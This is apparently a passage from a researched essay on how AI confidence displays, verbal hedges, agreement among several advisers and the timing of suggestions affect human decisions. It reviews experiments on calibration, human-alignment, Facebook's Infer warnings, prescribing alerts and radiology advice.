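Developers include honest confidence as an aim in their behaviour guidelines. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets high standards of honesty, and in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes "Calibrated" as one of the properties in it. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists "Express uncertainty" among OpenAI's rules as a guideline, meaning a default that context can override. OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in an August 2026 update, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

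The measurements show how far models are from the goal these rules set. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow it. A model can also express uncertainty in every answer without helping anyone choose between answers, as assistant A does with its constant 80%. To find out whether a model's uncertainty is informative, someone has to compare its figures with outcomes on the kind of task at hand.

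### When a calibrated figure doesn't fit the person

Even perfectly calibrated figures with good resolution may not lead to the best decisions, because people combine them with their own judgment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved this in 2023 for decisions with two options. They assumed that a rational person never becomes less willing to act as the machine's confidence or their own rises. They showed that in some situations people who follow this rule always do worse than they could by breaking it, even if the machine is perfectly calibrated and the person is right more often when more confident.

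A hypothetical record of 200 suggestions to undo a release shows how this can happen. Before seeing the assistant's confidence figure, the engineer either suspects the release is at fault or doubts it. The table gives the share of suggestions that were right.

| Assistant's figure | Engineer doubts the release | Engineer suspects the release |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
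| 80% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |

The assistant is calibrated, since 35 of the 100 suggestions in the first row were right and 80 of the 100 in the second. The engineer's judgment is also informative, because the release was at fault in 60% of the cases where the engineer suspected it and 53% of the others. But when the assistant gives 35%, the release is more likely to be at fault if the engineer does not suspect it.

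This could happen if the engineer suspects large releases more than small ones. A large release produces many log entries, so a low figure means the evidence points to a cause other than the release. For a small release, a low figure may only mean that the assistant has few log entries to work from. The assistant's 35% averages over both situations.

With a break-even probability of 0.30, the best policy is to accept every suggestion marked 80%, but to accept those marked 35% only when the engineer doubts that the release is at fault. This gains an average of €6,000 per suggestion. No sensible engineer would do this, because at 35% it means undoing the releases that seem fine and keeping those that seem to be at fault. Among policies that don't use the engineer's judgment in reverse, the best is to accept every suggestion, which gains an average of €5,500.

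The condition that rules out such cases is called human-alignment. Write h for the person's own confidence and b for the machine's figure. Whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′).

Under this condition, if both the person and the machine are at least as confident in one kind of case as in another, the claim must be true at least as often in the first kind. In the table, moving from doubt to suspicion at 35% breaks the condition. If the condition always holds, some policy that never reacts backwards is the best overall. Small violations do limited harm. With the release example's costs, violations of up to 5 percentage points lose at most €1,150 per decision by the 2023 formula, and usually much less.

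Multicalibration can fix this if the groups are defined by the person's level of confidence. The assistant would first ask for the engineer's view, then replace its 35% with 50% if the engineer doubts the release and with 20% if the engineer suspects it. It would also replace 80% with 60% or 85%, depending on the engineer's view. The engineer could then accept every suggestion above 30% and get the full €6,000. However, the assistant would have to ask an extra question before every suggestion, and the fix depends on people reporting their confidence accurately.

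The theorem shows that such situations exist, not that they are common. To look for them in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed about 15,000 judgments that 471 people had made with AI advice on four tasks. People shifted their judgments towards the machine's figure, as the theory assumes. They outperformed the machine alone on only one task, recognising cities from photographs, which also had the best alignment. This is weak evidence that alignment was the reason, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways.

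Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then tested the idea with 703 people and a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They could change their guess after seeing the confidence figure from a perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers showed some groups a misleading selection of cards to vary how well players' confidence aligned with the AI's. Among players whose first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end with the best guess.

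However, these groups also saw different cards, so the difference between them may not be due to alignment alone. In a fairer comparison, another group saw the same cards as the worst-aligned group, but with figures corrected by multicalibration. The improvement was about two percentage points. The correction removed only part of the misalignment, so a better one might help more, but the measured benefit of realigning figures is small so far.

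Alignment could also make it easier to learn how to use a machine's figures. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) consider someone who makes T decisions in a row and learns the outcome after each. They measure regret, the total shortfall compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Suppose the person has H levels of confidence and the machine uses B different figures. In general, the person must learn what to do for each combination, and in the worst case regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T).

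With perfect alignment, the person needs only one cut-off on the machine's figure for each level of their own confidence. In the card game, with four levels and 13 figures, the person learns four cut-offs instead of 52 rules. A simple learning method then keeps regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many figures the machine uses. These formulas describe how regret grows but leave out constant factors, so they don't predict how many decisions a real engineer would need.

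The researchers replayed the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks to computer programs that learned from them. Programs that looked for cut-offs had less regret than one that learned every combination separately, except on the task of guessing people's incomes from census data. They succeeded even where alignment was imperfect because they need only a weaker condition. At each level of the person's confidence, claims must be true more often when the machine's figure is higher. The invented record of 200 suggestions meets this condition, so a program could learn to accept both figures when the engineer doubts the release and only the 80% figure when the engineer suspects it. The replays did not involve people, so they don't show whether a person would adopt a rule that seems backwards.

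The result also assumes that the person finds out what was true after every decision, whichever option they chose. A doctor who withholds a treatment may never learn whether it would have worked. An engineer who leaves the release in place will learn whether it was at fault only if someone later finds the cause.

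## How displayed confidence changes decisions

People nearly always accept more suggestions when the displayed confidence is high and fewer when it is low. If high confidence accompanies correct suggestions often enough, this response alone should improve their decisions. Experiments easily detect the change in acceptance but only sometimes find that decisions improve.

The cleanest test compares people who see suggestions with confidence figures to people who see the same suggestions without them. Several well-known experiments made other comparisons, which partly explains why their results conflict.

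### Evidence that it helps

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots who received advice from an automated aid while dealing with in-flight icing. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a graph of its confidence in each case. The pilots with the graph were less inclined to follow wrong advice. The aid was right in 89% of high-confidence cases but only 25% of low-confidence ones (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*). A pilot could therefore do well without judging the advice itself, by following it when confidence was high and rejecting it when confidence was low. Some pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice. This improves overall discrimination between right and wrong advice, but it also rejects the quarter of low-confidence advice that was right.

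In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, participants trusted AI predictions more when the confidence score was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60%, according to Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. However, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) note in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* that the participants' decisions did not become more accurate.

In an experiment presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered a puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The researchers called its confidence "calibrated" if a right answer came with high confidence or a wrong answer with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" if the reverse was true.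 After seeing the advice, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the seven miscalibrated ones. People were also more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one when the AI's answer was labelled high-confidence. The paper's index of that mistake was 0.46 for high-confidence advice and 0.14 for low-confidence advice.

The researchers chose eight puzzles on which the label pointed towards the right decision and seven on which it pointed away from it, so this is not calibration in the usual sense. Across all fifteen, the labels carried almost no information, and no group saw the AI's answers without labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that displayed confidence changes how often people accept suggestions, but it can't show whether displaying confidence helps them tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Everyone also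 solved the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). They rated calibrated advice only slightly more useful than miscalibrated advice (2.21 against 2.09). A company that designed its product to maximize these ratings would display more confidence than the software's accuracy justifies.

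*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, compared people who saw an AI's confidence with people who did not. The 135 participants each sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck", first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. One classifier was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Half of the participants saw only the classifier's top answer. The rest saw all 16 categories shaded green, with darker shades for higher confidence.

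With the best classifier, showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%, even though people changed their answers less often, which suggests they became better at judging when to change them. With the worst classifier, showing confidence raised the odds of a changed answer by 56% and lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23%. With the middle classifier, people changed their answers more often, but their final answers were not clearly better or worse.

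### The uncrewed-vehicle experiment

Tatasciore and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against displaying confidence. In their study, which used the same task as *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of a software recommendation that was right 75% of the time. Each student completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each, and learned after every mission whether the recommendation had been right.

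In the experiment, the students used the basic display for half of the missions and the fuller one, with the software's calculations, for the other half. Separately, 67 of the students saw a confidence label on every recommendation, and 64 never did. The label was either "highly confident", which meant 90%, or "somewhat confident", which meant 60%. The students learned these meanings in training, and both labels were accurate and equally common.

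| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 86% | 72% | 1.81 |
| Fuller display | 91% | 73% | 2.15 |
| No confidence label | 88% | 73% | 1.99 |
| Confidence label | 89% | 72% | 1.98 |
| Only missions labelled "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 1.87 |
| Only missions labelled "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 1.80 |

The fuller display improved discrimination and made students faster and more willing to agree with the software. The confidence label changed none of the averages, but students did respond to it. When the software was highly confident, they accepted more advice of both kinds and decided faster. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more advice of both kinds. These shifts cancelled out across missions, and discrimination was about the same at either confidence level.

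Two labels at 90% and 60% could not have helped much. Under the signal detection model, if both kinds of mistake count equally, a student with a d′ of 1.98 who used the labels perfectly would choose correctly in 88.7% of missions, and could reach 87.1% without them. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

The students did not use the labels perfectly either. When a recommendation was labelled highly confident, they chose correctly about 88% of the time, slightly less than the 90% they would have scored by accepting every such recommendation. They should have accepted more of these recommendations and saved their effort for the other missions.

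Replacing coarse confidence labels with finer scales does not always help. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. A computer aid gave its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39:1, or as a percentage. None of these scales made people use the aid better.

### When people see an exact probability

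Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied how people use a finely graded probability that they have good reason to believe. They paid 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each, based on Wikipedia, as true or false. Each statement appeared beside a probability that it was true, produced by GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities against the known answers and told participants so. Participants could search the web and saw the correct answer after each statement.

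On average, they were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). The following estimates from the paper show a pattern that isn't visible in the average.

| Displayed probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

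People did better than the AI when it was unsure, but worse when its displayed figure was below 33% or above 69%. The AI was most reliable in those cases, yet people overruled it too often. They also made less effort, spending about 40% less time on a statement marked 100% than on one marked 50%.

People check less and still disagree with the AI too much. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of this problem to people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to give the AI's figure its proper weight would add only 0.1. Putting in less effort had little effect on the quality of people's own judgments. In earlier work, Agarwal and other colleagues found the reverse among professional radiologists,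 who judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight.

From these results, the researchers derived a policy for dividing the work. Let x be the displayed probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of such statements that people classify correctly. A program that decides alone is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". The best accuracy available at x is therefore

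max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

The program should decide alone whenever x or 1 − x is greater than V(x), and otherwise leave the decision to a person. For this group, people should decide the statements for which x is between 33% and 69%.

Whether people should see the exact figure depends on the shape of V. Suppose 42% of a batch of statements have a figure of 24% and the rest have 81%, so the average is 57%. The estimates above predict an accuracy of about 76% if people see the separate figures and 64% if they see only the average. Hiding the separate figures would be better only if seeing them made people put in so much less effort that they lost more accuracy than they gained from the information, which did not happen here.

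A later experiment with new participants compared five arrangements.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's exact figure | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three figures (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The AI's exact figure | 74.9% |
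| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Only the average for the statements they receive | 74.7% |

When people decided every case, showing them the AI's confidence figure raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. This is the effect of advice as a whole, because people who weren't shown a figure didn't see the AI's prediction either. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of knowing the AI's answer from the value of knowing its confidence, and it doesn't report discrimination as such. Three confidence levels worked as well as exact percentages. Once the AI handled the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its figure on the others added 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. Confidence was useful mainly for choosing which cases the AI should decide and which people should.

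The best division of cases between people and AI also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements when it could search the web. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if people responded to its figures as they had to GPT-4o's, the best policy would assign people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, and would beat full automation by only 0.4 percentage points. Requiring a person to decide every case would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

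The policy turns the most confident suggestions into automatic actions, which suits a task where calling a true statement false does as much harm as calling a false one true.

### Doubt expressed in words

Language models often express uncertainty in a phrase rather than a number. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested such phrases on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In one group, half of the AI's answers opened with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", and in another, half opened with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

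People who saw the first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (75% against 81%) and gave more correct answers (73% against 64%). The impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People who had no AI were right 74% of the time, so the hedges at most offset the harm from an AI that was wrong on half of the questions.

An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues helps show whether hedges make people better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones or just less willing to accept any answer. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. These rates give a d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, of 1.26 without the hedge and 1.29 with it, so the hedge mainly made people less willing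 to accept the AI's answer. With the impersonal phrases, d′ fell from 1.18 to 0.91.

People who never saw a hedge had a d′ of about 0.76. The first-person group scored well above that, even on answers without a hedge. Seeing doubt expressed in some answers may have made people check all of them more carefully, but this evidence is tentative because each person saw only four wrong answers.

Random hedging improved overall accuracy because the AI was so often wrong. At the rates for the first-person group, a hedge lowers accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI is right and raises it by 8.4 points when the AI is wrong. Hedging every answer would therefore reduce overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time.

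Small differences in tone affect how people respond to a statement. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger in which "probably" persuaded people more than "possibly", and "I feel like" more than "It feels like". They also describe a study of an AI system named ShapeBot, in which people's reliance on the system depended on whether the wording was "thinks" or "knows". A first-person phrase that makes a warning more persuasive could do the same for an unjustified assurance.

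Adding an explanation to a suggestion can also make people more confident, whatever its tone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When they also saw a written or visual explanation, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%, but their confidence in their own answers rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. A long answer may therefore seem more certain than a short one without being more accurate, though the study did not vary length on its own.

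### Frequencies, ranges and lists of answers

Many people find percentages hard to interpret, and psychologists have long recommended counts of cases instead. Cao and colleagues tested both formats with 50 people who judged whether photographs showed skin cancer or a harmless mole. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the answer of an AI that was right on 12 of the 15 images. Depending on the group, the AI's answer appeared with no confidence information, the model's raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or a calibrated frequency.

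Only the people who saw the AI's confidence as a frequency switched to its answer more often when its confidence was higher, but there was no evidence that this helped them avoid its mistakes. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 for people who saw no confidence. There were too few of these cases to detect anything but a large difference.

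The wording of the frequencies may also have had its own effect. For a confidence of 72%, people read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The 51 comes from applying the 72% twice, so a rise in confidence from 60% to 90% takes the final count from 36 to 81. People may have responded to this wider spread. If so, a plain "72 out of 100" might have done no better than "72%".

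A range suits a quantity better than a single probability does. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment on house prices in which Prabhudesai and others showed the possible values as a pattern of dots. This display made participants slow down and think more analytically. The shop's assistant could similarly forecast that failed checkouts will settle between 0.3% and 1.5%.

When a question has several possible answers, the display can give a probability for each one. Cohen and colleagues tested this in two further experiments, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. On visual puzzles, people who saw the full list of probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, but accuracy did not differ reliably among the four groups with AI support. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people who saw the list did no better than people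 who saw only the AI's answer.

| LSAT questions | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The probabilities made people more sceptical of both right and wrong answers, while the explanations helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Unlike a probability, a written argument about a logic problem contains steps that the reader can check. On the visual puzzles, where a written argument is harder to compare with the picture, people given the same kind of explanation corrected wrong answers least often, 16.2% of the time.

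### Agreement among several AI advisers

Agreement between advisers signals confidence even without a stated confidence level. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AIs on predictions such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Three advisers improved accuracy over one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

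Agreement among advisers is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time and all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right about 93% of the time (0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027)). With five advisers, it is right about 99% of the time. If the advisers all make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time, however many advisers there are. The advisers in this experiment were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions. They were all trained on the same 500 examples, so their agreement was probably much weaker evidence than it appeared to be.

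### What design guidance recommends

A warning of uncertainty usually makes people accept fewer suggestions, which reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm each mistake does. Guidance such as Zhao and Xu's design standards and OpenAI's rules for its models mostly treats disclosing uncertainty as a safeguard, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports.

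High confidence labels can do as much damage as low ones, although the usual advice concentrates on low confidence. Marking some suggestions as doubtful implies that the rest are safe. In the vehicle experiment, students rejected 74% of wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident" but only 64% of wrong advice labelled "highly confident".

Kim and colleagues recommend that companies test their wording with users before release and that regulators avoid blanket requirements to express uncertainty until there is more research. They note that a draft of the EU's AI Act called for developing and evaluating ways to prevent overreliance. Evaluation seems the more important part, because a company could comply with a rule that merely required a confidence figure by showing one that had no effect on users' decisions.

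Some researchers have proposed distorting the displayed confidence to offset people's errors. Fregosi and colleagues describe work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which an AI that appeared more confident than it was sometimes led people to better decisions. This improvement is plausible where people respond too weakly to the displayed confidence, as the fact-checkers did. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit may fade once people learn that the figures are exaggerated, and people would then have good reason to distrust undistorted figures too.

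### Why the results conflict

Poor calibration explains some of the failures. In the photograph experiment, the classifier whose confidence made people less accurate was also the worst calibrated, but its accuracy was low too, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues could not separate the two effects. However, the vehicle labels were accurate and brought no benefit, and the fact-checkers underused figures they knew to be calibrated. For the skin images, calibrated percentages guided people no better than raw ones.

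Resolution seems to matter at least as much. The pilots' aid was right 89% of the time at high confidence and 25% at low, while the vehicle software was right 90% and 60% of the time. If each pair of labels were equally common, the resolution would be 0.10 for the pilots' aid and 0.02 for the vehicle software, so the pilots had far more to gain from looking at the display.

A confidence figure also helps little if people can't do better than the machine when it is unsure. The AI made three mistakes on Cao's skin images. Its raw confidence was 94% on an image that 86% of participants had judged correctly by themselves, and 82% on another that 74% had judged correctly. Its confidence was low, at 64%, only on the third image, where 88% of participants had made the same mistake. The figures therefore discouraged people from overruling the AI on the two mistakes that most of them could have corrected,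 and encouraged them to overrule it on the one that most could not.

The fact-checkers were better able to add to the AI's accuracy, since their judgments had little correlation with the AI's and were more accurate on uncertain statements. Even so, a statistical model that optimally combined their judgments with the AI's figures reached only 75.3% accuracy, two percentage points above the AI alone, so no display could have gained much more than that from their judgments.

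People's confidence in their own answers also limits how much the AI's displayed confidence can influence their decisions. In Cohen's three-stage experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on the five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. That is reasonable if people are right when they feel sure, but the fact-checkers often weren't. Showing them their own past accuracy might help more than improving the display of the AI's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest training people to weigh their own confidence and the AI's properly, but have not tested this.

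Feedback on outcomes does not explain why displaying confidence helped in some experiments and not in others, although it should teach people how far to trust a confidence figure. The students learned the outcome after every mission and gained nothing from seeing confidence. The fact-checkers learned it after every statement but made too little use of the confidence shown. The people sorting photographs learned it after every image, and confidence helped or hurt them depending on the classifier. Each experiment lasted a single session, so months of feedback at work might have a larger effect.

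The remaining possible explanation is that only some groups could tell from a low confidence rating what to do next. For the pilots, a low rating meant that rejecting the advice was usually right. Kim's participants could look the answer up, and the share who reported doing their own internet search rose from 23% to 34% with first-person hedges. The students couldn't tell what to do from "somewhat confident", because the advice was still more likely to be right than wrong, and they could only examine the same display for longer.

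One result counts against this explanation. The two kinds of information did not work better together than apart, although Tatasciore and colleagues had expected low confidence to prompt students to use the fuller display at the right moments. The students may have had enough time to examine every mission anyway. Tatasciore and colleagues note that people in Wiczorek and Manzey's experiments, where graded alarms did help, had another task to do at the same time. A confidence level may be more useful to someone who can check only a few suggestions and has to choose which.

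The shop's engineer is often in that position. Given only "80% confident", the engineer doesn't know whether to check anything. "80% confident; the main alternative is a fault at the payment company, and a five-minute check of the error log would show which it is" gives the same probability and a way to resolve the doubt. None of these experiments compared messages like these two.

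## When a suggestion should appear

A well-worded suggestion can still go unread if it appears at a bad moment. The designer of an assistant has to make three separate decisions: at what point in a person's work a suggestion appears, whether it appears before or after the person has formed a view, and how often to interrupt. For example, a dose card that appears while a doctor is signing an order comes at a convenient point and after the doctor has chosen a dose, but the doctor may already have been interrupted too often that morning.

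### The point in the work

Facebook uses a program called Infer to find bugs by examining code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes two ways the company delivered Infer's warnings. At first, Infer ran every night on the whole Android app's code. The Infer team looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer examine each code change when a programmer submitted it for review by colleagues, and post its warnings as comments in the review. Developers fixed over 70% of these. The analysis and the rate of false alarms, which the team put below 20%, were the same in both cases.

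Other accounts roughly agree. Facebook gave a fix rate of around 80% when it released Infer publicly, and a slide in *Keynote Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* dates the episode to 2014 and gives fix rates of about 0% and about 70%. All these accounts come from people close to the tool. None gives the number of warnings behind the 70%, but the gap between the two rates is far too large to be chance.

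However, other things changed along with the timing. During a review, programmers are already thinking about the code, whereas to act on a warning from the nightly list, they had to drop one problem and recall another. The review comment also reached the person who had just written the code. With the nightly list, the team had to guess who should fix a bug, and the person who caused it might have left the company. Finally, Infer normally reports only new problems during a review, while the nightly run covered the whole app. Some of the old bugs may have done so little harm that ignoring them was reasonable. To measure the effect of timing alone, Facebook would have had to send the same warnings to the same authors a day or a week later.

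The fix rate is also a kind of acceptance rate, because Facebook counts a warning as acted on when the programmer changes the code so that the warning disappears, even if it was a false alarm.

Lists of warnings can work for people whose job is to read them. Facebook's security engineers, for example, can search and filter all the findings of Zoncolan, a program similar to Infer, outside code review. Most programmers, though, need to see a warning while they are still discussing the change. Infer usually takes 15 to 20 minutes, and Facebook's engineers think an hour or more could be too late.

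Hospital alerts show a similar pattern. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues observed 18 healthcare professionals on three heart wards in London and recorded 119 alerts (the abstract gives 199, but the counts in the paper add up to 119). Staff overrode 80% of the alerts that appeared during ward rounds and 51% of those at other times.

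| Alert | Overridden during ward rounds | Overridden at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk of blood clots | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Review the antibiotics | 31 of 41 (76%) | 26 of 44 (59%) |

The clot alert was a prompt to complete an assessment that junior doctors usually did in the afternoon. On a ward round, they had no time to do it before the team moved to the next patient. The antibiotic alert fitted the round better because the team was already reviewing drugs. The difference in its override rates could be due to chance.

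A doctor who overrides an alert during a round may only be postponing the task. If the doctor dismisses the clot alert at ten and completes the assessment at three, the alert still counts as overridden. Bell and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate, but they found that a badly timed alert can itself cause harm. The clot alert appeared for every drug until someone completed the assessment or gave a reason for skipping it. One doctor who was entering several drugs forgot to press the override button for the patient's potassium, and so did not prescribe it.

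Alerts can also be made less intrusive. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, studied a hospital in Seoul where warnings appear in a line under the prescription while the doctor is typing it. The warnings don't block the screen, and they disappear if the doctor revises the order as advised. Over 18 months, 993 doctors received 2.7 million of these warnings and overrode 61.9%. Cha and colleagues consider this low compared with the 49% to 94% in earlier reports, but they had no comparison group with pop-ups. The override rate also began to climb after about a year, and was on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

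### Before or after a first judgment

If people see advice before thinking about a case, the advice may become the starting point for their judgment. Asking for their answer first should prevent this, but it could take longer or make them reluctant to change their minds.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease, were present. An AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this advice with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the advice and could then revise them.

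| | Advice at once | Advice after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 s | 191 s |

Radiologists who saw the advice immediately were more willing to follow it, right or wrong, than those who saw it later. The two groups' discrimination was about the same, with a d′ of roughly 2.1 for immediate advice and 2.0 for later advice on clear-cut findings. The flags seem to have influenced the immediate-advice group more. That group reported 20% of findings that the AI rated just below the 60% cut-off for flagging and 48% of those just above it, while the later-advice group reported 25% and 40%. This anchoring was mostly limited to non-urgent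 findings. Radiologists reported 67% of flagged critical findings with immediate advice and 65% with later advice.

The group that answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and revised only about 5% of those where they disagreed with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision and that reopening a finished analysis takes effort. The equal times are less informative, because the average time per X-ray ranged from about one minute to over six, and a real delay could easily go undetected in so small a group.

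A formula from Berger and colleagues helps explain why the order made so little difference to accuracy. Let h be the person's accuracy and a the AI's. Assume that their errors are independent and that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. When the AI disagrees, people adopt its answer with probability R if it is right and F if it is wrong. Their final accuracy is then

h × a + h × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − h) × a × R.

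If showing advice at once raises both R and F by the same amount x, accuracy changes by

x × [(1 − h) × a − h × (1 − a)] = x × (a − h).

The AI was right on 94% of findings, and the radiologists who answered first were right on about 90%. Even if immediate advice made people 20 percentage points more likely to switch, it would raise accuracy by only 0.8 points. By the same formula, a first judgment should help when people are more accurate than the AI, because anything that makes them more likely to follow it lowers their accuracy.

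The AI had a larger lead in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). The study gave 70 US doctors written cases to diagnose with a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, and the AI alone averaged about 87%. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which is harder to attribute to chance. They took 631 seconds per case on average, against 688 for the others. That gap could also be due to chance, but it widened to 92 seconds and became statistically significant after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

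The AI was anchored too. Doctors who answered before using the AI pasted their answers into the program along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its output suggests that it did not. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not been given any answers, its list contained all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses only 3% of the time. A program that asks for the user's view first should therefore withhold it from the model until the model has produced its own answer.

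Time pressure makes the disadvantage of asking first clearer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. Some participants saw timers on the screen.

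| | Average score | Time per puzzle | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, advice at once | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% |
| No timers, advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% |
| Timers, advice at once | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| Timers, advice after a first answer | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |

Without timers, none of these differences was statistically significant. With timers, asking first added 14 seconds to each puzzle and reduced overreliance, but scores were similar. At these speeds, someone could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with immediate advice and 22 with later advice. Immediate advice would lead to more correct treatments but also more mistakes, so the better timing depends on whether waiting or receiving the wrong medicine would harm a patient more.

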